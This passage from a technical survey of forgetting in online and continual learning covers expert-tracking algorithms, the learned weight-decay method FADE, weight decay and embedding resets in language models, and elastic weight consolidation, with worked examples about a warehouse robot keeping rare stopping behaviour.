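Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, answered Freund's question with an efficient algorithm. A posterior here is the list of weights after a Hedge update. Instead of dividing the shared weight equally, the learner gives it out in proportion to a blend of earlier posteriors:

w_new = (1−s)·ẇ + s·Σ_q γ_q·ẇ_q.

The sum includes all earlier rounds q and the equal starting weights, and the mixing coefficients γ_q add up to 1. The simplest choice is a plain average. In the example, B led for about 2 percent of the past, so it gets about 2 percent of the shared weight, compared with 0.1 percent under fixed share. B then overtakes A within 18 rounds.

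The proof rests on the fact that every expert keeps at least a fraction s·γ_q of the weight it had in round q. Returning to that earlier state therefore costs at most ln(1/(s·γ_q)). Bousquet and Warmuth got a better bound by making γ_q inversely proportional to the age of the posterior. For log loss, regret is then at most

m·ln n + 2k·ln((T−1)/k) + k·ln(m−1) + k + k·ln ln(eT).

The ln n term now appears m times instead of k+1 times, but timing counts twice because the learner must both leave the current state and find the old one.

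Exact weighting by age requires storing every past posterior. Bousquet and Warmuth reduce this to about n·ln t numbers at round t by averaging old posteriors in blocks. A plain average of all past posteriors needs only 2n numbers and performed about as well in their experiments, despite its weaker bound.

Those experiments used artificial data with 20,000 experts. In the basic test, the best expert changed every 200 rounds but always came from the same pool of three. Hedge stayed with the first expert throughout. Fixed share recovered after each switch, with about the same extra loss every time, while mixing recovered faster whenever an earlier best expert returned. In a longer test, the best expert cycled three times through a pool of ten. Fixed share was slightly better during the first cycle, when each best expert was new, and mixing was better afterwards.

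Another test alternated 200 rounds in which one expert was best with 50 rounds in which another was. The short sections gave fixed share too little time to switch, and it did worse than Hedge, which stayed with the first expert. Mixing also switched too slowly at first, but each short section left some of the second expert's weight in the past posteriors. After five such sections, that expert's weight could recover in time to be useful. Repeated brief use can therefore build up a memory, although most emergencies are far rarer than 50 rounds in every 250. Bousquet and Warmuth also set the parameters to their theoretically best values, which depend on the number of switches and the size of the pool.

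### How much of the saving the theory guarantees

The 240 bits in Freund's problem do not include the roughly 803 bits needed to specify when the 100 switches happen in 10,000 rounds. Exact counting lowers the 240 to 196, because the order of the pool does not matter and each switch can go only to one of the three other experts in the pool. The ideal total is therefore about 999 bits. Freund's method achieves this total by tracking every group of four experts, but there are about 46 billion such groups.

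Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth found a faster algorithm with a tighter bound in *Putting Bayes to sleep* (2012). They imagined many copies of each expert, with each copy awake in some rounds and asleep in others. Four copies that take turns can reproduce the whole comparison sequence. The calculation needs only two weights per expert, one for its awake copies and one for its sleeping copies.

Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, showed that this algorithm is a form of mixing past posteriors. It keeps a list v of remembered weights and updates both lists in each round:

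w_new = (1−s)·ẇ + s·v, and v_new = (1−λ)·v + λ·ẇ.

Robinson and Herbster also proved a better bound, in which the second timing term is added only when an old expert returns, not when a new one first appears.

The table applies the tightest of these published bounds to 10,000 rounds, 100 switches and a pool of four, with log loss measured in bits.

| Method | Bound with 1,024 experts | Bound with 1,048,576 experts | Numbers stored |
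|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 1,818 | 2,828 | n |
| Mixing, plain average | 2,177 | 2,217 | 2n |
| Mixing, weighted by age | 2,006 | 2,046 | about n·ln t, if approximated |
| Koolen and colleagues | 1,810 | 1,850 | 2n |
| Robinson and Herbster | 1,790 | 1,830 | 2n |
| Freund's exhaustive method | 999 | 1,039 | infeasible |

With 1,024 experts, the best efficient method has a loss bound only 28 bits lower than fixed share's, out of a possible 819. In Robinson and Herbster's bound, returning to a remembered expert adds about 9.7 bits, while naming a new one adds 10. With a million experts, naming one takes 20 bits, and memory lowers the bound by about 1,000 bits in total. Actual losses may be lower than these upper bounds, but the bounds show a clear advantage for memory only when the pool is a very small part of a very large set of experts.

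The best settings for the first column are s = 0.01 and λ = 0.0032, which give the remembered weights a retention horizon of about 310 rounds. Because B's remembered weight shrinks geometrically during its 5,000-round absence, B would need about 40 rounds to overtake A when it returns, longer than under fixed share. Settings that minimise a bound for frequent switches can therefore make a rarely used expert recover more slowly than it would with no memory.

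The settings also depend on numbers that are unknown in advance, such as k and m. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) trains a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose the settings as the data arrive. After each round, it sets the learning rate, the amount of shared weight and the experts that receive it. If the next favourite gets a fraction q of the shared weight, the term in the bound for identifying it falls from ln n to ln(1/q). Hu's method had the lowest average regret in all seven types of changing environment in a synthetic test and also did best on a household electricity benchmark.

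### Experts that have to be learned

All of these methods start with a fixed list of experts, such as the robot's three finished shelf maps, but most online learners have to find good weights in a continuous space. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) studies this continuous problem, with a comparison strategy that switches k times among m points in d dimensions. For losses with the same kind of curvature as before, a learner could cover the space with a fine grid and treat each grid point as an expert. Its regret would be of order md + k, ignoring logarithms, but the grid can have exponentially many points. The known efficient methods relearn after every switch and have regret of order dk.

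Assos and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can close this gap completely, even when the comparison strategy alternates between just two points. The proof assumes a conjecture about how hard it is to find a planted pattern in a random hypergraph. Under this result, the worst-case regret of any efficient algorithm must grow roughly like k√d. With d = 10,000 and k = 1,000, that is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 21,000 for the grid. Memory matters less for strongly convex losses, because relearning after a switch then adds little regret in any number of dimensions.

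The experts may also keep learning, so the designer must decide which data each one learns from. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) notes that mixing past posteriors suits experts that learn from all the data, and develops versions for experts that learn only from the segments in which the comparison strategy uses them. If the robot's holiday map trained on the ordinary layout all year, it could be wrong by December, and restoring its weight would not bring back what it had learned about the holiday layout.

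### Rare failures and total loss

Even with perfect experts, regret is a poor measure of safety because it adds up losses over all rounds. Suppose one of the robot's experts correctly predicts that the robot should stop for a person in a dark aisle, but has had almost no weight for months. Fixed share and mixing both keep some weight on that expert, but they raise it only after the other experts have made serious mistakes. A delay of 18 or 24 rounds adds a negligible amount to the total loss over 10,000 rounds, even though the person may be hurt in the first round of the delay.

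Capping losses can further hide such a failure. Hu divides each raw loss by a scale and caps the result at 1, which keeps rare spikes from destabilising the weights, but the guarantee then applies only to the capped losses. If the scale is the loss from a wrong shelf, an injury with a loss 10,000 times as large also counts as 1.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. They instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and maximise the product of these chances, so a single disastrous round can ruin the whole score. Their learner can ask a mentor for help. They prove that in general any algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class learnable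 in the standard online setting, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero.

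## Learning a separate decay rate for each weight

In both directional forgetting and fixed share, the designer decides how fast old content fades. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) let a model learn this speed separately for each weight from its own prediction errors. Their method, FADE (Forgetting through Adaptive Decay), adapts weight decay, a standard part of neural network training.

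### Weight decay as forgetting

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

w_new = (1−λ)·w + α·δ·x.

Engineers mostly use weight decay as regularisation, because keeping weights small can reduce overfitting and stabilise training. Weight decay also makes a model forget, because the current weight is a sum of past updates and each update fades at the decay rate λ, over about 1/λ steps.

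In AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, λ is the weight-decay coefficient multiplied by the learning rate. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, show that AdamW's weights are therefore a moving average of recent updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the common coefficient of 0.1, λ is 0.00003 and the average covers about 33,000 updates.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this decay erases training data. They trained a small language model on text that contained benchmark questions, some repeated 144 times, then continued training on text without them at four strengths of weight decay. The model's advantage on those questions faded over about 120 updates at the strongest setting and over tens of thousands at the weakest. In every case it faded faster than the decay formula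 predicts, and the model forgot some even with no weight decay, as expected if interference also erases content.

Bordt and colleagues then applied the formula to large training runs. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had lost nearly all direct contribution from the first 40 percent of its data. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate the same for the first 10 percent, assuming a coefficient of 0.1. Early data can still have indirect effects because they influenced later training.

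Weight decay is cruder than the tracking filter's forgetting because it moves the estimate towards zero, whereas the filter discounts the evidence behind the estimate without changing the estimate until new data arrive. Suppose the right value of a weight is w*, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. On average, learning moves the weight by α(w*−w) per step and decay moves it by −λw, so it settles at α/(α+λ) of the right value. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, that is 83 percent. Apart from the effects of noise, a weight with a fixed, non-zero right value does best with no decay. Decay may help a weight whose right value keeps changing sign, because it removes part of the old value before the next change.

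### How FADE learns the rates

FADE stores each decay rate as λ_i = exp(γ_i). This keeps λ_i positive, and adding a fixed amount to γ_i multiplies λ_i by a fixed factor. For a linear model, each example triggers four steps:

1. The model predicts w·x, sees the true answer and computes the error δ.
2. It adjusts the decay rate: γ_i,new = γ_i + η·δ·x_i·g_i, and λ_i = exp(γ_i,new).
3. It updates a sensitivity trace: g_i,new = g_i·[1 − λ_i − α·x_i²]⁺ − λ_i·w_i.
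4. It updates the weight: w_i,new = (1−λ_i)·w_i + α·δ·x_i.

Here η is the step size for learning decay rates, and []⁺ replaces a negative number with zero.

The trace g_i estimates how the current weight would differ if γ_i had been slightly higher. More decay would have left a positive weight smaller, so a weight that has stayed positive has a negative trace. The last term in step 3 adds the effect of the latest shrinkage. The bracket reduces the effect of earlier shrinkage, because decay shrinks the difference and ordinary learning corrects part of it.

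Step 2 uses each new error to adjust the decay rate, based on whether past decay helped or hurt the prediction. Suppose a positive weight has λ_i = 0.01 and a trace of −0.2, with x_i = 1 and η = 1. If the prediction is 0.5 too low, a larger weight would have helped, so γ_i falls by 0.1 and λ_i falls to 0.0090. If the prediction is 0.5 too high, λ_i rises to 0.0111. A weight that repeatedly has to grow back therefore decays more slowly, while one that errors keep pushing towards zero decays faster. FADE does this without a signal that the task has changed.

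The derivation omits any effect of γ_i on other weights, which keeps computation and memory low. FADE stores only two extra numbers per weight, γ_i and g_i, and avoids the large matrix that recursive least squares needs.

Ramesh and colleagues apply FADE only to a neural network's final layer, whose outputs are a linear function of its inputs, and train the other layers with an ordinary optimiser. For classification, each class has its own δ, calculated by subtracting the network's predicted probability for that class from 1 if the class is correct and from 0 otherwise. Forget gates in recurrent networks also learn what to discard, but they act on short-term activations and usually respond to each input, whereas FADE acts on long-term weights and changes its decay rates slowly.

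### Learned step sizes and the linear test

FADE uses the same approximations as IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), which learns a separate step size for each weight. *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) introduced IDBD, which raises a weight's step size when successive updates push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they alternate.

In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) tested IDBD on a drifting quantity much like the one in the two-speed tracker. They changed the speed of the drift every 50,000 steps, and IDBD's step size followed the ideal value. RMSProp, a common optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, adjusted its step size in the wrong direction. Faster drift made the errors larger, so RMSProp took smaller steps when larger ones were needed.

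Ramesh and colleagues first tested FADE on a task that Sutton designed for IDBD. A linear model receives 20 random inputs at each step. Five have true weights of +1 or −1, and the other 15 have weights of zero. Every 20 steps, one of the five non-zero weights changes sign. The table gives the mean squared error over 200,000 steps, averaged over ten runs with the best settings for each method. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary gradient update with a single step size.

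| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.628 | 5.119 |
| SGD with fixed decay | 2.726 | 4.087 |
| FADE | 1.653 | 3.044 |
| IDBD | 1.486 | 2.937 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.301 | 2.718 |
| IDBD with FADE | 1.246 | 2.646 |

In the noiseless test, FADE reduced the error by 39 percent compared with fixed decay. IDBD alone did better than FADE, and combining the two did best. However, most of the combination's improvement over IDBD alone could be achieved by adding fixed decay to IDBD. Learning the decay rates lowered the error by only another 4 percent.

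In a noiseless run, the decay rate λ of the five relevant weights settled near 0.02, giving a retention horizon of about 50 steps. Each of these weights changes sign once every 100 steps on average. For the 15 irrelevant weights, λ rose to about 0.9, which erases almost everything at each update, even though their true values are always zero and so never become outdated. A high learned decay rate therefore doesn't prove that a mapping is outdated, since it can also mean that the correct value is zero.

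### Outputs that change at different speeds

The second experiment mixed stable and changing content in one network. Ramesh and colleagues built a "teacher" network with 32 inputs, 256 hidden units and 20 outputs, and trained a "student" of the same shape to reproduce its outputs. The teacher's hidden layer never changed, and six of its outputs were stable. For seven fast outputs, each incoming weight had a 50% chance of changing sign every 500 steps. For the other seven, this happened every 7,500 steps. The student saw one example at a time and had no replay buffer.

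Over the last 500,000 of 2 million steps, the student trained with FADE and SGD had a mean squared error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0138 for AdamW, the best baseline, and 0.0167 for SGD with ordinary weight decay. FADE with Adam (AdamW without its weight decay) reached 0.0087. FADE may have done worse with Adam than with SGD because its trace doesn't account for Adam's momentum.

All the learned decay rates started at 0.0001. FADE raised them for the fast outputs, lowered them for the stable ones and gave the slow outputs rates in between. This reduced the error on all three groups compared with keeping λ at 0.0001. This experiment is the closest of the three to the warehouse robot's problem of keeping a wheel model while replacing a shelf map, because the same layer held both lasting and short-lived mappings.

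### Reshuffled labels

The third experiment used EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. The network saw one image at a time, predicted its label, then learned from the true label. Every 2,500 steps, the experimenters randomly reshuffled the labels, so images of one character might take another's label. The characters' shapes did not change, so the features in the hidden layers stayed useful while the mapping from features to labels became outdated.

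The strongest earlier method on this task was weight clipping, from *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024). It limits each weight to a fixed range, set as a multiple of its initialisation range, and leaves weights within that range unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues argue that weight decay pulls useful weights towards zero along with useless ones, so the network has to relearn the useful ones. In their runs of 1 million steps, clipping was the only method whose accuracy kept improving.

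Ramesh and colleagues ran the task for 5 million steps, or 2,000 reshuffles. They also tested a variant in which 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout, using the settings they had chosen for the full reshuffle. The table gives average accuracy over each run, with each prediction scored before the network learned from the answer.

| Method | All labels reshuffled | 24 of 47 labels fixed |
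|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.119 | 0.448 |
| SGD | 0.258 | 0.735 |
| SGD with decay in every layer | 0.335 | 0.694 |
| AdamW | 0.372 | 0.541 |
| Weight clipping with SGD | 0.612 | 0.719 |
| FADE with Adam | 0.750 | 0.808 |
| FADE with SGD | 0.807 | 0.841 |

When about half the labels stayed fixed, SGD did better without weight decay than with it, although neither version had been retuned for this variant. FADE did better than both. The figures are averages over all the classes, so they don't show how well the network kept the 24 stable labels.

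### Where the improvement comes from

In these comparisons, FADE differs from the baselines with weight decay in two ways. It learns the decay rates, and it applies decay only to the final layer instead of every layer. Setting η to zero separates the two effects, because FADE then applies fixed decay to the final layer alone. The table shows the best SGD result for each arrangement, except the 0.694, which comes from settings chosen for the full reshuffle.

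| Experiment | Fixed decay, every layer | Fixed decay, final layer | Learned decay, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student (error) | 0.0167 | 0.0099 | 0.0073 |
| All labels reshuffled (accuracy) | 0.335 | 0.801 | 0.807 |
| 24 of 47 labels fixed (accuracy) | 0.694 | 0.830 | 0.846 |

On the full reshuffle, applying fixed decay only to the final layer accounts for almost the whole gain, and learning the rates adds 0.006. All label mappings expire at once in this task, so separate rates help little. They help more in the teacher-student task, where outputs change at different speeds and learned rates cut the remaining error by 26 percent. Still, about 70 percent of the total improvement over SGD with decay in every layer came from the choice of layer. Ramesh and colleagues point out that earlier continual-learning benchmarks had apparently overlooked the simple baseline of fixed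 decay in the final layer.

AdamW's settings suggest why the choice of layer matters so much. On the full reshuffle, it did best with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a coefficient of 0.1, which give a λ of 0.00005 and a horizon of 20,000 updates, or eight reshuffles. On the final layer alone, the best fixed λ was 0.001, with a horizon of 1,000 updates, less than half the time between reshuffles. AdamW settings with λ = 0.001 in every layer did worse, probably because a rate fast enough to clear old labels also erased useful features, which is Elsayed and colleagues' objection to weight decay. Restricting decay to the final layer largely avoids this problem, but the designer has to know in advance which layer will hold the outdated mappings.

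Learning the rates also makes the starting value less important. On the full reshuffle, fixed decay on the final layer gave accuracies from 0.531 to 0.801 as λ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. FADE with η = 0.5 gave 0.743 to 0.806 from the same starting values. When 24 labels stayed fixed, the best fixed λ fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. Keeping λ at 0.001 gave an accuracy of 0.810, while FADE reached 0.841 without retuning.

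FADE recovers more slowly from a very low starting decay rate, possibly because the trace is smaller at low rates. In FADE's equations, the trace settles at −λw/(λ+α) with steady inputs of size 1. At α = 0.005, this is about 80 times smaller for λ = 0.00001 than for λ = 0.001, so errors change the decay rate much more slowly.

FADE also needs a value for η, and the best values in the three experiments ranged from 0.01 to 2. Degris and colleagues found a similar weakness in IDBD. When they varied the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, IDBD's best η shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain SGD stayed the same. FADE should be similarly sensitive in regression, because if the targets become ten times larger, so do δ and g_i, and each change in γ_i becomes 100 times larger. Within one task, though, FADE worked well over a fairly wide range of η.

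FADE worked less well when Ramesh and colleagues applied the same equations to the hidden layers too. Accuracy on the full reshuffle was 0.535, compared with 0.807 for FADE on the final layer alone and 0.335 for SGD with fixed decay in every layer. The extended version was also sensitive to the starting decay rate. The equations assume that the prediction is linear in each weight, which is not true for hidden layers.

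### Inputs that fall silent

None of these experiments tests rare content. In the linear task, every input varies at every step, and in the EMNIST task, each label appears about 53 times on average between reshuffles. FADE's equations imply what would happen to a weight whose input is rarely active, but Ramesh and colleagues do not report the inference that follows.

Suppose the warehouse robot has an input that is zero unless a person is standing in a dark aisle, and the right weight on it is 1. While the input is zero, the change in γ_i is η·δ·0·g_i = 0, so the decay rate stays where it was. Decay continues at that rate. After T silent steps, a weight that started at w₀ and a trace that started at zero have become

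w = (1−λ)^T·w₀ and g = −λ·T·(1−λ)^(T−1)·w₀.

The weight shrinks steadily. The trace grows in size as the effect of the decay accumulates, peaks after about 1/λ steps, and then fades because the weight and all record of how it shrank are decaying to zero. The table uses λ = 0.001 and w₀ = 1. The last column shows how much λ falls when the input returns with a value of 1, if η = 0.1 and no other input contributes to the error.

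| Silent steps | Weight | Trace | Fall in λ on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.091 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 2.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.0067 | −0.034 | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | −0.0005 | 0.005% |

After 5,000 steps without an emergency, the robot has lost more than 99 percent of the weight and makes almost the largest possible error. This is strong evidence that it should have kept the weight, but FADE barely lowers the decay rate because the trace that connects the error to past decay has also faded. After 10,000 steps, the correction is about 70 times smaller than after 5,000. So when emergencies are further apart, the robot needs slower decay but can learn less from each emergency.

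Keeping half the weight through 5,000 silent steps would require λ to fall to about 0.00014. If each return restored the weight to 1 and reset the trace to zero, FADE would need about 140 returns to reach that rate. In practice, a single update with α = 0.005 restores less than 1 percent of the weight. A larger η would speed up the learning but also make everyday decay rates more sensitive to noise.

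A rare class in a classifier faces a further problem, because its inputs may be active every day. Suppose the robot's network chooses between actions and "stop" is hardly ever correct. On each ordinary example, the error for "stop" is minus the probability the network gave it. Where an active input has a positive value and a positive weight towards "stop", the trace will usually be negative. The product of error, input and trace is then positive, so λ rises. FADE therefore learns a faster decay for the weights that favour stopping, though it learns this slowly if the network gives "stop" a low probability. Ordinary gradient updates also push these weights down, so they shrink through interference as well as decay.

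A simple safeguard would be to suspend decay whenever a weight's input is zero, much as directional forgetting keeps information where no data arrive. Ramesh and colleagues do not test this rule. It would protect the dark-aisle input but not help the rare class, whose inputs are active. It would also preserve an outdated weight while its input stayed at zero.

### Resetting the embedding layer

Earlier work on language models had also shown that it helps to choose where to forget. The embedding layer of a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and the layers above it, called the body, process those lists. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, on English text for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced the whole embedding layer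 with random numbers and left the body unchanged.

They then froze the body and trained new embeddings on only 5 million tokens of another language. Separately, they trained the body to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, and combined it with the new embeddings. Across 14 other languages, average accuracy on this task was 62.7 percent with resets and 53.3 percent without. In English, the resets lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 85.1 percent. Accuracy rose most in Thai, from 35.3 to 59.7 percent, but fell three points in Vietnamese. After only 5,000 training updates to the embeddings for a new language, the model with resets averaged 57.8 percent and the standard one 37.2 percent, which is close to guessing.

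Mikel Artetxe, one of the researchers, explained in Quanta Magazine's *How Selective Forgetting Can Help AI Learn Better* that the model "becomes used to resetting", so a new language disrupts it less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the body learns more general reasoning because it cannot rely on particular embeddings, although they do not test this explanation directly. Their method does not detect which content is stale. They chose the layer by hand and erased all of it on a timer, including the embeddings for both common and rare words.

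In *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024) applied the resets to text-generating models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They first trained the models on 12 languages, then adapted them to 14 more. Models with resets did best on six of seven multilingual benchmarks. They also kept more of their ability in the original 12 languages. In the largest standard model, adaptation lowered the average translation score for those languages from 0.241 to 0.163, while the model with resets scored 0.240 after adaptation. The models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the benefit would persist in much longer training runs.

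More recent work has returned to decay across the whole network. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different AdamW weight decay coefficients, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Models trained with coefficients above the usual 0.1 generally learned the new tasks better. For the model with the longest training relative to its size, a coefficient of 0.1 gave the best text prediction, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Choosing the coefficient by text prediction alone would therefore give too little decay for a model that has to keep learning.

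In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that decay at the usual strength does not prevent loss of plasticity. They trained models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually began to learn it more slowly. This took longer in larger models, but doubling the number of weights made the time only about 1.8 times as long. The researchers suggest stronger decay, weight clipping and resetting inactive units as possible remedies, but have yet to test them on these models.

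## Protecting important weights with a penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls each weight towards the value it had after earlier training, rather than towards zero as weight decay does, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and many later penalties keep its form.

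### Fisher information as importance

The method starts from Bayes' rule. If a network learns task A and then task B from independent data, the probability of a weight setting w given both datasets satisfies

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on B with its sign reversed, and the last term does not depend on w. The middle term, the posterior after task A, therefore contains everything A's data contributes. A learner with the exact posterior would not need to see A's data again.

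Computing that posterior is infeasible for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value w*_i after task A. The curve is narrow if the weight's Fisher information F_i is high. Training on B then minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (c/2)·Σ F_i·(w_i − w*_i)²,

where c is the penalty strength. The penalty acts like a spring of stiffness c·F_i that ties each weight to its old value, which is why the method is called elastic.

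Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. To estimate it, engineers run the network on examples from task A. For each example, they draw an answer from the network's predicted probabilities and compute the gradient of that answer's log probability with respect to each weight. F_i is the average of the squared gradients for weight i.

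For a linear model with noise of variance 1, F_i is the average of x_i². This is the i-th diagonal entry of the information matrix R from recursive least squares, divided by the number of measurements. EWC stores only the diagonal instead of the full matrix, so it loses information about combinations of weights. In the earlier example of the robot driving along a curve, the data determine only the sum of the drive and turn parameters, but the diagonal gives each parameter an importance of 1. As a result, EWC penalizes changes in the sum half as much as it should, and it also penalizes changes in the difference, which would do no harm.

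In large networks the mismatch can be much worse. *Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two layers with the same average Fisher information can differ in their greatest sensitivity by a factor as large as the layer width. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the researchers measured an early stage about 135 times as sensitive as the final layer. They recommend strong penalties on early layers and weak ones on later layers. FADE's results are consistent with this advice, since most of its gain on reshuffled labels came from restricting decay to the final layer.

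### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced this drop, but the network could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in sequence and stayed accurate on all of them. Earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on at most two.

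The networks shared more weights between tasks when the tasks were more alike. When the shuffle affected only an 8-by-8 square of pixels, different tasks relied on similar weights in every layer. With a 26-by-26 square, tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output.

The Atari experiments used sets of ten games, drawn from 19 that a standard agent could play at human level. The agent being tested played the games in random order and returned to some several times. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The agent's total stayed below 1 without the penalty, but with it the agent learned several games, although it did not match ten separately trained networks.

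Besides the penalty, the agent had a module for recognising the current game, some weights specific to each game, and a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised. Protection for a game began only after 20 million frames of play.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then added noise to the weights of agents trained on a single game. Noise that mostly spared weights with high Fisher information did less damage than uniform noise, so the measure identifies important weights. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did just as much damage as the noise shaped by it. They concluded that EWC is too confident that some weights are unimportant.

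### A conflict over one weight

Suppose old data want a weight to be −1 and new data want it to be +1. The total loss is

½(w−1)² + (cF/2)(w+1)²,

which is lowest at w = (1−cF)/(1+cF). If both pull equally, cF = 1 and the weight settles at 0, which is wrong for both. A stiffer penalty with cF = 9 gives −0.8, and a weaker one with cF = 1/9 gives +0.8. If L_B is an average over examples, as in most implementations, collecting more new data does not change the result.

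If the old mapping is stale, the right value is +1 and the penalty on this weight should be zero. If both mappings are valid in different situations, no single value works, and the network needs another input to distinguish the situations. F is the same in both cases because it measures how much the weight mattered, not whether the mapping is still correct. Fisher information will tend to be highest for the weights that encode the robot's most visited shelves, so after a restocking the penalty will hinder correction most for those shelves.

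The shuffled-digit test cannot reveal this problem, because every old shuffle remains valid and counts towards the score.

### Importance that fades at a fixed rate

The original method adds a penalty for every task, so its memory use keeps growing. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, proposed online EWC, which keeps one running total of importance. After each task it sets

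F_total,new = (1−λ)·F_total + F_task,

and centres a single penalty on the latest weights. It also rescales each task's Fisher values so that every task counts equally when it enters the total.

Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on 50 alphabets from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, one alphabet at a time. The table gives average test accuracy over all the alphabets.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Numbers stored |
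|---|---|---|---|
| Training without protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

Both forms of EWC made new learning harder when the tasks differed greatly. After training on one to five other Atari games, networks using EWC reached 49 to 57 percent of a dedicated network's score on a new game, while networks trained without protection reached 98 to 125 percent. Schwarz and colleagues argue that a network of fixed size has to forget some old tasks to make room, and that discounting the importance of weights for old tasks lets it do so gracefully. When tasks came back several times, more forgetting could raise overall performance.

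The discount does not depend on what each task contains, so online EWC again has a single retention horizon, measured in tasks instead of updates. The online EWC result in the table used λ = 0.05, which gives a horizon of 20 tasks. After 49 further tasks, only 8 percent of the first alphabet's importance is left.

As in recursive least squares with ordinary forgetting, the record of the evidence for a weight fades, but the weight itself does not. If the weight in the earlier example stays at −1 for 49 tasks while cF falls from 1 to 0.08, conflicting data will then move it to about +0.85. This is good if the weight encodes an old shelf location, but dangerous if it encodes stopping when a person steps into the aisle.

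### A second penalty that favours the new task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, tried to release old knowledge only where it hinders new learning. They call this active forgetting with synaptic expansion and convergence, after a process in fruit flies in which learning first adds connections between neurons and then prunes them. For each new task, the method works as follows:

1. It trains a temporary set of weights v on the new task alone, with no penalty.
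2. It measures the Fisher information G_i of each temporary weight.
3. It trains the main network with a penalty towards the old weights and another towards the temporary ones, then discards the temporary set.

The loss in the third step is

L(w) = L_B(w) + (c/2)·Σ F_i·(w_i − w*_i)² + (d/2)·Σ G_i·(w_i − v_i)².

A forgetting factor β between 0 and 1 determines the strength d. At β = 0 the learner keeps the whole posterior from the old tasks, and at β = 1 it returns to the prior it had before those tasks. The second penalty's strength grows in proportion to β/(1−β). In theory, the best β maximizes the probability of the new task's data. Since that probability is hard to calculate, Wang and colleagues suggest a grid search.

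The old penalty remains at full strength, so the method outweighs old knowledge but does not delete it. If the best weight is −1 for the old data and +1 for the new data, and all three terms are equally strong, the weight settles at 1/3. If the second penalty is nine times as strong as the other terms, the weight reaches 0.82.

Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks. When they grouped the classes at random, average accuracy was 69.2 percent with EWC and 72.3 percent with their method. When each task contained a different category of objects, which made old knowledge less helpful, accuracy was 51.7 percent with EWC and 55.2 percent with their method.

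The effect was larger on three sequences of eight Atari games. Starting from weights learned on earlier games lowered performance by 31 to 54 percent compared with starting from random weights. Active forgetting improved learning of new games by 28 to 51 percent over EWC. In the image experiments, where Wang and colleagues measured retention directly, models with active forgetting retained old tasks about as well as those with EWC, so the gains came from better learning of new tasks.

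Success on the new task therefore determines how much the model forgets. The model can forget a valid stopping behaviour as readily as an outdated shelf map if either slows learning of that task. The experiments do not test whether the method can distinguish between them.

### Utility as a gate on each update

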